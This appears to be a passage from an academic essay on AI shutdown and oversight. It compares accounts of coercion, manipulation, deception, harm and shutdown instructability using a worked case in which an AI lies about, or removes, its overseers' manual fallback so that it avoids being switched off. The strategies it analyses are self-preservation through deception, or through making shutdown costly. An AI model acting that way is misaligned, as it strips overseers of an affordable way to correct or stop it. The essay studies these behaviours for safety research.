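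Even so, the overseers don't quite fit Wood's account. After open removal they still have two options, though one is worse than before. If a loss of 6 is too large for shutdown to count as a real option, a loss of 5 from running a faulty AI hardly seems acceptable either. The overseers' position also changes little at the point where their decision changes. They would shut the faulty AI down if that meant losing 4.9, but if it meant losing 5.1, they would let it run and lose 5. They have two options in both cases, so counting options gives no reason to call only one of them coercion.

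Other accounts of coercion fit this case no better. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. The AI uses no force against the overseers, and it imposes a loss on them outright instead of threatening to do so unless they comply. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) also require force or a threat to make someone worse off, and add that the coercer must lack an independent right to impose the restriction. But they also say that exploiting a person's dependence can amount to coercion, and one of their examples is ransomware, which locks people out of their own data until they pay. An AI that ends the fallback resembles ransomware, but it makes no demand, because the overseers' own interests then lead them to do what it wants.

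A closer parallel comes from an old dispute about employment. *Coercive Wage Offers* describes Zimmerman's 1983 argument that the more exploitative a job offer workers accept, the more likely they are to prefer a different starting position that employers are keeping them from obtaining. This kind of argument concerns how someone came to face a poor set of options, as well as the choice they made from it. By this reasoning, the AI wronged the overseers when it ended the fallback, before they had anything to decide.

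London and Heidari provide a formal condition that captures part of this idea. Let $Q$ be the set of lives open to a person before an interaction, $M$ the best of these by the person's own valuation $v$, and $Q'$ the set open to them afterwards. The interaction is permissible only if

$$\forall b \in M\ \ \exists b' \in Q' :\ v(b') \succeq v(b).$$

For each of the best lives available to the person before, something at least as good must still be available. The condition concerns whole ways of living, so it applies to a single shutdown decision only by analogy. When the fault appears, the overseers' best option is worth 0 at baseline, −5 after removal and 1 after repair, so removal fails the condition and repair passes. The false report doesn't change the real options, so it passes if we count what is truly available. London and Heidari still treat deception as a violation to the extent that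 it reduces a person's opportunity to pursue what matters to them.

### What has to be hidden

An AI cannot deter anyone with a penalty they don't know about. If the AI removed the fallback but convinced everyone that it still existed, the overseers would ask for shutdown as soon as the fault appeared, and only then discover the penalty of 6. Their expected utility would be −1, worse than in any of the six variants, and the AI would gain nothing, since its expected reward would stay at the baseline of 0.5. The removal can influence their request only if they know about the penalty, so it can be covert only if something else is hidden.

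In concealed removal, the AI hides its part in creating the cost. The AI could also admit to ending the manual process but hide its purpose, for instance by saying it wanted to save money when it actually wanted to prevent a shutdown. Open removal as described could include this case, since the overseers know that the AI removed the fallback but may not know why.

| What the overseers know after removal | AI's expected reward | Overseers' expected utility | Result under the sorting rule |
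|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | −1 | Covert, but the request doesn't change |
| The cost | 1 | −0.5 | Candidate for manipulation |
| The cost and the AI's part in it | 1 | −0.5 | Depends on whether a hidden purpose makes it covert |
| The cost, the AI's part and its purpose | 1 | −0.5 | Coercion, unless they assent |

Recent definitions make the third row more likely to count as manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that warns people about manipulative tactics in conversation, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Overseers who think that the AI was saving money lack full understanding in this sense, even though they watched it end the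 fallback. The removal is also not fully open under the definition of covertness used by Carroll and colleagues, because the overseers saw it happen but don't know that the AI is *trying* to change their behaviour.

It is less clear that hiding its role helps the AI. One can check by revealing the hidden fact to the overseers before they decide. If they learn that the report was false, they shut down the faulty AI and avoid a loss of 5. If they learn that the AI ended the fallback, they still face a choice between −5 and −6, and they still let it run. The lie therefore depends on concealment, but removing the fallback does not. Calling the removal manipulation rather than coercion because it was concealed changes the label without identifying why the overseers let the AI run.

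That result depends on the example's assumption that the overseers draw no conclusions about the AI from what it did. Suppose instead that, on learning of the AI's role, they expected an additional loss of $s$ from letting it continue. They would shut down a faulty AI if $-5 - s < -6$, that is, if $s$ exceeded 1, so even a modest suspicion would give the AI a reason to hide what it had done. They would shut down an AI without a fault only if $s$ exceeded 10. Disclosure before the removal would let the overseers forbid it, which is worth 2.5 to them on average, whereas disclosure afterwards may come too late to be of use. Work on causal games contains a related distinction between interventions that other players can see before they choose and those they cannot.

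The same problem affects attempts to measure manipulation through changes in belief. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* treats belief shift as a measurable short-term effect of manipulation and examines whether disclosure can counteract it. Since the lie and the removal make shutdown seem worse by the same amount, the measured belief shift would be the same for both. A warning could reverse the shift after the lie, but it should not do so after the removal, because the new belief is correct.

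The definition also covers some covert conduct that seems harmless. Suppose an AI secretly repairs its own fault to avoid being switched off. It has an incentive to change its overseers' decision, it acts on purpose, and the overseers don't know what it is doing. The repair therefore meets the abstract's definition of manipulation, even though it leaves the overseers better off. Some overseers would still object, since they may want to know when an AI modifies itself. Anyone who thinks the repair isn't manipulation would have to add the fourth axis, harm, to the definition.

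### Harm and the choice of comparison

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a definition of harm that can be calculated from a causal model. It builds on the leading philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. The paper's opening example shows why average outcomes are not enough to measure harm in this sense. Half the patients with a disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the remaining 20 per cent. Under either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive. But the first kills no one, while half of those killed by the second, or 10 per cent of all patients, would have survived untreated.

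To calculate harm, choose a default action $\bar a$ for comparison. Suppose the agent took action $a$ in context $x$, with outcome $y$. The harm is

$$h(a,x,y)=\int_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\},$$

where $y^*$ ranges over the outcomes that the default might have produced and $U$ is the affected person's utility. The formula counts only the cases in which the person would have done better under the default. Benefit, $b$, has the two utilities the other way round, so it counts only the cases in which they would have done worse. Richens and colleagues prove that the two add up as one would hope:

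$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,x]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \bar a,x]=\mathbb{E}[b\mid a,x]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid a,x].$$

If the baseline is the default in the shutdown case, the AI can't harm or benefit the overseers when there is no fault, because they get 4 whatever it does. When there is a fault, they would have got 0 under the baseline. False report and removal give them −5 instead, which is a harm of 5. A fault occurs half the time, so the expected harm is 2.5. Repair gives them 1 when there is a fault, so it has an expected benefit of 0.5 and does no harm.

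Another default is a world without the AI, in which the manual process does the work and the overseers' utility is 0. This stretches the definition slightly, since the AI's absence is not one of its actions, but the comparison has some precedent. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares an expert's predictions made with a system's help to those the same expert would have made alone, so the system can do harm only where the unaided expert would have been right.

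| The AI's act | Harm against baseline | Benefit against baseline | Harm against no AI | Benefit against no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| False report | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Removal, in all three variants | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Repair | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The expected harm of lying or removal is 2.5 under both comparisons, because a faulty AI would have left the overseers with 0 either way. Compared with having no AI, however, the overseers also benefit from the half of cases in which it works, so their net loss shrinks from 2.5 to 0.5. If the fault probability were below 4/9, this loss would become a net gain. At 1/4, for example, overseers who had lost the fallback would be 1.25 worse off than at baseline but 1.75 better off than without the AI. The AI's supplier could then truthfully say that it had done more good than harm, while omitting that it had taken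 away a better arrangement.

A third comparison is even more misleading, because it makes an AI look better for having made itself harder to replace. It compares keeping the AI with switching it off today, after the fallback has gone. Shutdown now gives the overseers −6, so keeping the AI benefits them by 10 when it works and by 1 when it is faulty. The average benefit is 5.5 and the harm is zero.

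Richens and colleagues say that the natural default depends on the question. For example, it is a placebo when assessing a drug and a standard clinical policy when assessing a doctor's negligence. For the overseers, the natural default seems to be the arrangement they had before the AI interfered, because the complaint against the AI is that it made that arrangement worse. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead adds a default utility to the causal model, but someone still has to decide what level of utility the overseers were entitled to expect.

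Harm could serve as a penalty in training, given a suitable default. Richens and colleagues subtract $\lambda h$ from the utility that an agent maximises, where $\lambda$ measures the agent's aversion to causing harm. Subtracting the same term from the AI's reward, with the baseline as default, gives lying and removal an expected reward of $1-2.5\lambda$, while repair still gives 1. Repair is then the best action for any positive $\lambda$. If repair is impossible, the baseline is best when $\lambda$ is above 0.2. If the designers instead used shutdown after removal as the default, the penalty for continuing to run would be zero.

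Harm thus distinguishes repair from removal, which an incentive on the request could not do. But it does not distinguish lying from removal, and it does not measure influence. If removing the fallback raised the loss from shutdown only to 4.9, the overseers would ask for shutdown as before, and the AI would have failed to sway them. The expected harm would still be 2.45, almost the same as when the AI succeeds.

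Whether to include harm in the definition of manipulation is a matter of choice, and recent papers differ. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which sets out a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by AI, first asks whether something is manipulation and then whether it is wrong, partly by considering whether the influence benefits the user. On this approach, an AI that quietly repairs itself could be manipulative without doing anything wrong. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion, and identifies it by whether it circumvents or weakens a person's ability to reason, not by covertness. Separating the two questions helps the fallback, because people who disagree about the word "manipulation" can still agree that the overseers lost 2.5.

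### Manipulation in the open

Franklin and colleagues recommend using covertness as a proxy for manipulation, but they note that some manipulation is overt. People can know that someone is guilt-tripping them and still give in, and many would call that manipulation. Franklin and colleagues conclude that covertness is a good proxy on average but that relying on it can backfire.

The sorting rule handles guilt trips badly. Someone who recognises a guilt trip and resents it is aware of the influence and doesn't assent, so under the rule it counts as coercion. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion uses a narrower sense of the word, which it says fits most philosophical usage and which excludes emotional manipulation and wheedling. A guilt trip usually involves no force, and often no threat, so it doesn't fit Kiener's definition either. It seems to belong under manipulation,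 but manipulation was supposed to be covert. Carroll and colleagues discuss an account that would include guilt trips by treating manipulation as a form of pressure, but that account drops the covertness requirement.

The usual reply is that covertness comes in degrees. A person may realise that a friend is trying to make them feel guilty without noticing how the friend chose the moment, or how strongly the guilt is affecting their judgement. They are then partly unaware of how the friend is influencing them, which is enough to meet the definition. This reply is plausible for many guilt trips, but less convincing when the target could describe the whole technique and gives in anyway. Under the taxonomy in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, an act can count as manipulation without having every listed feature. Covertness could then be typical of manipulation without being required, although a list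 of typical features classifies cases less definitely than a definition does.

The objection bears on open removal. Suppose that the AI leaves the fallback alone but openly pleads with the overseers not to switch it off, and that their guilt would make a shutdown worse for them by the equivalent of 5 or more. They would then keep a faulty AI running, just as they would if it had removed the fallback. In both cases, they know what the AI is doing, they haven't agreed to it, and they keep the AI running because one of their options has become worse. If the plea is manipulation despite being open, then openness alone cannot show that the removal isn't manipulation. The remaining difference is that guilt may distort how the overseers judge a shutdown, whereas after open removal they judge it correctly.

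## The view that manipulation works by damaging belief or reasoning

Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that manipulation works by giving people false beliefs or impairing their reasoning. After the AI openly removes the fallback, the overseers keep it running even though it is faulty, because they correctly judge that shutting it down would be worse. If these philosophers and researchers are right, the AI may have wronged the overseers by removing the fallback, but it did not manipulate them into keeping it running.

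The best argument for this view is that a false report and the open removal of an option have different remedies. Independent advice and another week to think would probably expose a false report. If the manual process had been openly removed, the same help would only confirm the overseers' decision, and they would need a new manual process to be better off.

The view also keeps the definition of manipulation from becoming too broad. A supplier that raises its prices changes its customers' options, and so does an employee who resigns, but few people would call either manipulative on that ground alone. Ordinary definitions seem consistent with this view. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, compares definitions from medicine, politics and law, and finds that in all of them the manipulator influences a decision through some form of deception or trickery.

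Damage to reasoning is harder to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the popular phrase "bypassing reason", taken literally, covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, but leaves out most of what people call manipulation. If the phrase covers every non-rational influence, it includes dressing well for an interview and graphic warnings about smoking. In Massimo Renzo's more careful version, a manipulator interferes with someone's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons, so that they fall short. The overseers do not fall short after open removal, because they respond as they should to the strong reason the AI has given them to keep it running.

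### A definition for language agents

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, proposed a definition for AI systems that act only by producing text. Such a system's communication is manipulative if a human registers something from it and responds in a way that benefits the system, and if the response results from any of these causes:

- the communication bypassed the human's rational deliberation;
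- the human adopted a faulty mental state;
- the human is under pressure, because the agent imposes a cost on anyone who doesn't do what it says.

The definition doesn't require intent, which is difficult to attribute to an AI. The benefit condition does part of the same work, because it separates manipulation from mere error. Designers usually know what objective they gave the system, so they can check whether the human's response served it. In the side-effect variant, the AI gains nothing from continuing to run, so the overseers' decision doesn't benefit it and the definition doesn't apply. (The verdicts and figures for the shutdown case are again original.)

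Only the first two causes concern damaged reasoning. The third includes pressure through costs, so the definition is mixed and could cover open removal, but its wording raises two difficulties. First, ending a manual process isn't a communication, although the AI's truthful report that the process has gone is one. Second, the cost must be for not doing what the agent *says*. An AI that removed the fallback and then asked the overseers to keep it running would arguably qualify, but one that removed it and made no request would not, even though the overseers would face the same cost and make the same decision. The researchers wrote the definition for systems that can only talk, and extending it to systems that also act would mean replacing "says" with something like "wants".

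Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition is broad. It includes frightening pictures that stop people smoking, and perhaps jokes and stories with a twist, which depend on a momentary false belief. They would rather know about harmless cases than miss dangerous ones.

They treat deception separately, with a definition adapted from research on animal signals. Deception occurs when a receiver registers Y from a signaller and responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X, but X is false. They add that Y may be the withholding of a signal, because people expect an AI that works for them to cooperate. With this addition, concealed removal appears to count as deception, even if the overseers would have made the same decision had they known about the AI's role. They hear nothing about that role and carry on as if the AI had none, which benefits the AI.

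### Deception in causal games

A causal game extends a causal influence diagram to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, used one to describe an AI that deceives a human to avoid being switched off. The AI, S, is either aligned with human preferences ($V=1$) or not ($V=-1$), with equal probability, and it knows which. It chooses whether to help humans ($D^S=1$) or not ($D^S=-1$). The human, T, sees that choice but not the AI's type, and then leaves the AI on ($D^T=1$) or shuts it down ($D^T=-1$). Their utilities are

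$$U^S = V D^S + 10\,D^T, \qquad U^T = V D^T.$$

An unaligned AI's utility falls if it helps, but falls ten times as much if it is shut down. If the human shuts down any AI that doesn't help, an unaligned AI gets 9 by helping and −9 by refusing. Aligned and unaligned AIs therefore both help, and the human never shuts either down. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither side could do better by changing only its own policy. The human's utility averages 0, whereas a human who knew the AI's type would always get 1.

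Ward and colleagues define an incentive to deceive without mentioning beliefs or intentions. At an equilibrium, S has an incentive to deceive T about V if three conditions hold:

1. S has an incentive to influence T's decision. In other words, S has some policy, worse for itself than its best one, that would have led T to decide differently, however T best responded to it.
2. S has no such incentive in an altered game in which T observes V.
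3. With S's policy held fixed, T would decide differently after observing V.

The shutdown game meets all three. If the human could see the AI's type, nothing the AI did would affect the decision, and the human would shut down the unaligned AI.

Open removal fails this test. The overseers already observe the true cost of shutdown, and Ward and colleagues prove that no one can have an incentive to signal a variable to someone who already observes it whenever they make a decision. The AI still influences the overseers' decision by changing the cost itself.

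The example needs a small change to cover the false report, because the definition assumes a human who responds optimally to the AI's actual policy. Overseers who knew that the AI always reported the fallback gone would ignore the report. Suppose that the fallback sometimes disappears for unrelated reasons, with probability $q$, and that the overseers cannot check. If the AI always says the fallback is gone, their expected loss from shutting down a faulty AI is $6q$, against 5 from letting it run. They keep it running only if $q$ is above 5/6, so informed and rational overseers can be fooled only if the AI's claim is usually true. Above that threshold, the false report meets all three conditions.

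This definition has a problem if the AI can also remove the fallback. The AI could then influence even overseers who saw the true cost, because it could raise that cost. The second condition fails, so by this definition the AI no longer has an incentive to deceive, even in an equilibrium where it is lying. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that when an agent can influence a decision both by signalling and in some other way, it is unclear how to separate the incentives without modelling beliefs.

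A later definition, from *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023), does include belief, along with intention, both inferred from behaviour. An agent believes a proposition $\phi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\phi$ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that $\phi$ is false. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would accept an alternative policy were that outcome guaranteed anyway. S deceives T about $\phi$ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes $\phi$ although it is false, and S does not believe $\phi$.

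Their example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees this choice wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is retreating if it is weak. A weak signaller therefore defends to avoid an attack. The opponent doesn't attack, just as it wouldn't if it had seen that the signaller was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak.

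This definition applies to the overseers in the original case, who take the report at face value. Let $\phi$ be "shutdown costs 6". After the false report, if the fault appears, the overseers carry on as they would if they had observed $\phi$, but they would shut down if they observed that $\phi$ was false. They therefore believe $\phi$, which is false and which the AI doesn't believe. The AI also intends their decision, since it would do just as well with the baseline if they were certain to keep it running. If no fault appears, the overseers carry on whatever shutdown costs, so in this technical sense they have no belief about the cost, and the same lie doesn't count as deception.

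For concealed removal, the relevant proposition is instead "the AI had no part in ending the fallback". In the example as described, learning the truth would not change the overseers' decision, so by this definition they don't believe the proposition and the AI hasn't deceived them. But if learning the truth would make them suspicious enough to shut down a faulty AI, they hold a false belief that affects their choice, and concealed removal is deception.

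| Variant | Deception, Kenton and colleagues | Manipulation, Kenton and colleagues | Deception, Sahbane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report | Yes | Yes, through a faulty mental state | Yes, when the fault appears |
| Open removal | No | Only as pressure, if the AI also asks to stay on | No |
| Concealed removal | Arguably, as a withheld signal | As for open removal, or if the AI's role would matter to the overseers | Only if the AI's role would change their decision |
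| Side-effect removal | No | No, because the AI gains nothing from the decision | No |
| Repair | No | No | No |

### An experiment and a law

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports an experiment based on the idea that manipulation undermines reasoning. Researchers at Google DeepMind recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India for nine studies of the model Gemini 3 Pro. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. About a third read one-sided information cards, and the others discussed the topic with the model for at least five rounds. The model had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. The researchers told it to use specific manipulative techniques in one version, and in the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive or invent information.

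Participants rated their position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, then chose whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques. These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

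The model used at least one of these techniques in 30.3 per cent of its responses when told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when given only the goal. The extra manipulation often made no difference to the outcome. On public policy, both versions changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. The model had its greatest effect in finance, where both versions did better than the cards at strengthening beliefs, reversing them and getting people to stake money. It had the least effect in health, where the version without manipulation instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing belief. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning others and causing doubt about one's surroundings correlated with more change in belief. These correlations within conversations don't show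 that a technique caused or prevented the change.

The design could not detect influence that works by changing people's options, because the researchers fixed the funds, supplements and bonus payments, and the model could change only what participants thought of them. The list of techniques has the same limit, since it includes *false* scarcity but not real scarcity that the AI has created. If an AI ended a manual process and reported this accurately, belief ratings might change a lot, but the search for techniques could find nothing wrong, and the result would look like successful honest persuasion. The researchers deliberately distinguish manipulation from coercion, which restricts what a person can choose, and from nudging, which rearranges how choices appear. A low score in such an evaluation is therefore no evidence about whether a model would remove a fallback.

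European law takes a similar approach. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The prohibition applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

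The false report fits this description if a loss of 5 is significant harm. Under open removal, the overseers also make a decision they would not otherwise have made and lose just as much, but they are fully informed when they decide. On a natural reading, Article 5 therefore doesn't prohibit open removal. A lawyer might reply that the AI impaired the overseers' ability to decide well by leaving them only bad choices, but this stretches the meaning of "informed". Krook has a different worry about the Act, that telling people they are talking to an AI doesn't protect them from emotional dependence on it. That criticism is compatible with the reasoning view, because a person with accurate information about an influence may still reason badly under it.

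### Manipulation by pressure

Other philosophers count some changes of options as manipulation. Faden and Beauchamp define manipulation to include changes to a person's actual choices, and they list manipulation of options alongside manipulation of information and psychological manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from Faden, Beauchamp and Nancy King in which a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. She may have no false beliefs, since the doctor changed her options by making his displeasure a consequence of refusing.

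The main reason to call this manipulation is that it resembles familiar cases. Someone who threatens to sulk unless a friend gives in, or a teenager who nags for a new phone, doesn't need to mislead anybody. These tactics seem to lie between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. The case also resembles what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "sludge", which is deliberately making an action harder than necessary so that people won't choose it. Sunstein discusses sludge as an application of a proposed right against manipulation. When a company makes subscriptions tedious to cancel, some customers keep paying because cancelling really isn't worth the trouble. The company has treated its customers much as the AI treated its overseers.

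Pressure accounts don't cover every change of options. Repair doesn't penalize anyone for shutting the AI down, so it isn't pressure, although it would fit Faden and Beauchamp's broader wording. Side-effect removal isn't an attempt to influence anyone. Changes that force a decision count as coercion instead. Kligman and Culver, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes, draw the line where it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist. After open removal, overseers who shut down a faulty AI anyway lose 6 instead of 5, so resisting leaves them only 1 worse off. That looks more like manipulation than coercion. If they lost 100 by shutting it down, resisting would leave them 95 worse off, and the same act would probably be coercion.

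Defenders of the reasoning view can answer that pressure is manipulative only when it causes a mistake. Noggle argues in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* that manipulative pressure works only if its target acts akratically, that is, against their own better judgement. A parent who thinks the phone is a bad idea but buys it just to stop the nagging makes that kind of mistake, while the overseers don't, because their better judgement favours the smaller loss. Joel Rudinow's account also implies that the pressure on the overseers isn't manipulative. He holds that pressure is manipulative only if it targets a supposed weakness that makes the person unable to resist, and preferring a loss of 5 to a loss of 6 isn't a weakness.

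This answer explains why an AI's plea for sympathy might be manipulation even though open removal is not. It is less convincing about the doctor. The patient may sensibly decide that a good relationship with him is worth taking an unwanted pill, and then she has made no mistake. Noggle would have to say that the doctor didn't manipulate her, which many people would find hard to accept. The same problem arises with the customer who rationally gives up on cancelling. The claim that all manipulative pressure depends on a mistake is the weakest part of the reasoning view, but without it the view has no general reason to deny that open removal is manipulation.

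Michael Klenk's account focuses instead on the manipulator's attitude. He argues that manipulators don't care whether their method reveals reasons to the other person. This describes the reward-seeking AI, which is indifferent between lying, removing the fallback and repairing itself. Klenk's account might therefore count openly removing the fallback as manipulation without treating pressure as a separate category. But it would also count repair as manipulation if the AI chose it with the same indifference, so it doesn't separate the act that helps the overseers from those that harm them.

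### Training against deception alone

The reasoning view may describe ordinary usage well and still be a poor basis for training. Suppose that designers penalise the AI for causing false beliefs, and that the AI cannot repair itself. It then gets slightly less than 1 for lying, 0.5 for the baseline and still 1 for openly removing the fallback, so it removes the fallback. On average, the overseers do no better than if it had lied, and they also lose the free shutdown, which a sceptical overseer could still have insisted on after a lie.

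A method tested by Sahbane and colleagues shows how this could happen during training. Their "shield" starts from a reference policy known to be safe and checks each better-performing candidate for deception. It rejects deceptive candidates and adopts an honest one as the new reference policy. In both of their small games, the trained agent learned the best honest policy. In the shutdown case, a shield that started from the baseline would reject the false report. It would accept open removal, which creates no false belief, and adopt it as the new safe policy.

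## The view that overseers need a shutdown they can afford

An AI that openly removes the fallback deceives nobody, and people disagree about whether it manipulates anybody. Carey and Everitt avoid that dispute in *Human Control* by looking for conditions that would together protect the overseers. One condition is that shutting the AI down must not leave the overseers below a neutral level of utility. On this view, removing the fallback is a problem because a shutdown would then leave them below that level, whether or not the influence that follows counts as manipulation.

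The conditions concern what the AI does and what results from it, not what it intends. Soares and colleagues had asked that an AI not *attempt* to manipulate its programmers, and Carey and Everitt accept that formalising that requirement directly would probably need a definition of intent. They chose a behavioural standard because people can test it without seeing the AI's internals or assuming that the AI maximises a utility function. Whether an AI meets the standard also depends on its overseers, so the same AI may pass with one group and fail with a less attentive one.

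### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A shutdown problem, in the full definition, is a structural causal influence model with one agent, two decisions and a path

$$D_1 \dashrightarrow H \dashrightarrow D_2 \dashrightarrow S \dashrightarrow U.$$

$D_1$ and $D_2$ are the AI's decisions before and after the overseers' request, and $S = 0$ now requires any other agents the AI has created to shut down too. Because $D_2$ and $S$ are separate, the model can represent an AI that decides to obey but can't, because other agents it created keep running. It can also represent people who shut the AI down whatever it decides. A policy $\pi$ solves the problem, or is *beneficial*, if $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \geq 0$, where zero represents a neutral outcome.

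**Obedience** means that the AI shuts down whenever the overseers request it:

$$P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1.$$

The intervention matters because it covers requests that the overseers never make. A weaker version requires only that the AI obey the requests it receives. In the worked case, overseers who have lost the fallback never ask for shutdown, so an AI that would have ignored a request still satisfies the weaker version.

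**Vigilance** means that the overseers request shutdown whenever they need it:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[\,U_{S=0} - U \mid \mathbf{pa}^H\,] > 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; H=0.$$

Here $\mathbf{pa}^H$ is the information the overseers have when they decide, and $U_{S=0}$ is the utility they would get if the AI shut down. The expectation is therefore what they expect to gain from a shutdown. The condition allows overseers to ask for a shutdown more often than necessary, so those who always ask are vigilant. An AI *ensures vigilance* if the condition holds with probability 1.

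Lying fails the test because the expected gain depends on the AI's actual policy, not on what the overseers believe about it. After the false report, the overseers of a faulty AI think they would lose 6 by shutting it down. Given that the AI lied, they would in fact lose nothing, so vigilance requires them to request shutdown, which they don't do.

**Caution** means that the overseers could shut the AI down without ending up below zero on average:

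$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0.$$

Carey and Everitt added this condition to rule out an AI that makes itself indispensable. Even a vigilant person need not ask for a shutdown that would do serious damage. They call an AI *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious.

The six variants sort as follows. (All results for the worked case, here and below, are original calculations.)

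| Variant | Obedience | Vigilance | Expected utility of a forced shutdown | Caution | Overseers' expected utility, U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Pass | Pass | 0 | Pass | 2 |
| False report | Pass | Fail | 0 | Pass | −0.5 |
| Open removal | Pass | Pass | −6 | Fail | −0.5 |
| Concealed removal | Pass | Pass | −6 | Fail | −0.5 |
| Side-effect removal | Pass | Pass | −6 | Fail | −0.5 |
| Repair | Pass | Pass | 0 | Pass | 2.5 |

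The lie fails the vigilance condition and the removals fail the caution condition, so the conditions separate changing beliefs from changing options without defining manipulation. Repair passes all three conditions, although it gives the AI the same incentive to control the request as lying or removal does. The three removals get identical results because neither the AI's motive nor its secrecy affects the loss of 6. Blaming the AI would require more information, but overseers who just want a switch they can use can reasonably treat the three removals alike.

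### Why the three conditions protect the overseers

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. Let $A$ be the set of situations, among those that can arise, in which letting the AI continue is worse in expectation than shutting it down. Vigilance means that the overseers ask for shutdown in all of these situations, and obedience means that the AI then shuts down. Carey sets out the remaining steps in full in his thesis:

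$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] &= \sum_{\mathbf{pa}\in A}P^{\pi}(\mathbf{pa})\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U\mid\mathbf{pa}] + \sum_{\mathbf{pa}\notin A}P^{\pi}(\mathbf{pa})\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U\mid\mathbf{pa}]\\
&\geq \sum_{\mathbf{pa}\in A}P^{\pi}(\mathbf{pa})\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U\mid\mathbf{pa}] + \sum_{\mathbf{pa}\notin A}P^{\pi}(\mathbf{pa})\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}\mid\mathbf{pa}]\\
&= \sum_{\mathbf{pa}\in A}P^{\pi}(\mathbf{pa})\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}\mid\mathbf{pa}] + \sum_{\mathbf{pa}\notin A}P^{\pi}(\mathbf{pa})\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}\mid\mathbf{pa}]\\
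&= \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \;\geq\; 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line holds because, outside $A$, letting the AI run is at least as good as shutting it down. The third holds because the AI shuts down inside $A$, so the overseers get the utility of shutdown there. Together, the two sums equal what the overseers would get by shutting the AI down every time. Only the last inequality uses the caution condition.

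In the baseline, $A$ contains only the case where the fault appears. The overseers get 2 on average, compared with 0 if they always shut the AI down. After open removal, $A$ is empty, because running a faulty AI (−5) is better than shutting it down (−6). Every step except the last still holds, and the proof shows only that the overseers' −0.5 is at least −6. With the false report, the proof fails earlier, at the third line, because a faulty AI keeps running in a situation that belongs to $A$. The overseers then get less than the 0 they would get by always shutting it down.

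So obedience and vigilance guarantee only that the overseers do at least as well as they would by always using the off-switch as the AI has left it. Removing the fallback lowers this guaranteed minimum from 0 to −6, and caution is the only condition that limits how far it can fall.

Caution and the other two conditions are together sufficient for the guarantee, but a good outcome doesn't require caution. If the probability of a fault were 1/4 instead of 1/2, overseers who had lost the fallback would still average 1.75, which counts as beneficial even though the AI fails the caution condition. The guarantee also ensures only that the overseers won't fall below neutral. An AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as Carey and Everitt point out, and still meet all three conditions. It might even manipulate people into being vigilant.

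They also claim that a cautious AI that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withholding information. The claim seems too strong for withholding information. Suppose the probability of a fault is 1/4 and the overseers learn of one only if the AI tells them. If the AI keeps the fallback but says nothing about faults, the overseers expect 1.75 from letting it run and 0 from shutting it down. They have no reason to ask for shutdown, so they count as vigilant, and the AI passes all three tests. If it had told them about each fault, they would have shut it down in those cases and averaged 3. Carey acknowledges in the thesis that researchers still need a theory of how to ensure vigilance, and in particular how to give an AI an incentive to tell its overseers everything they need to know.

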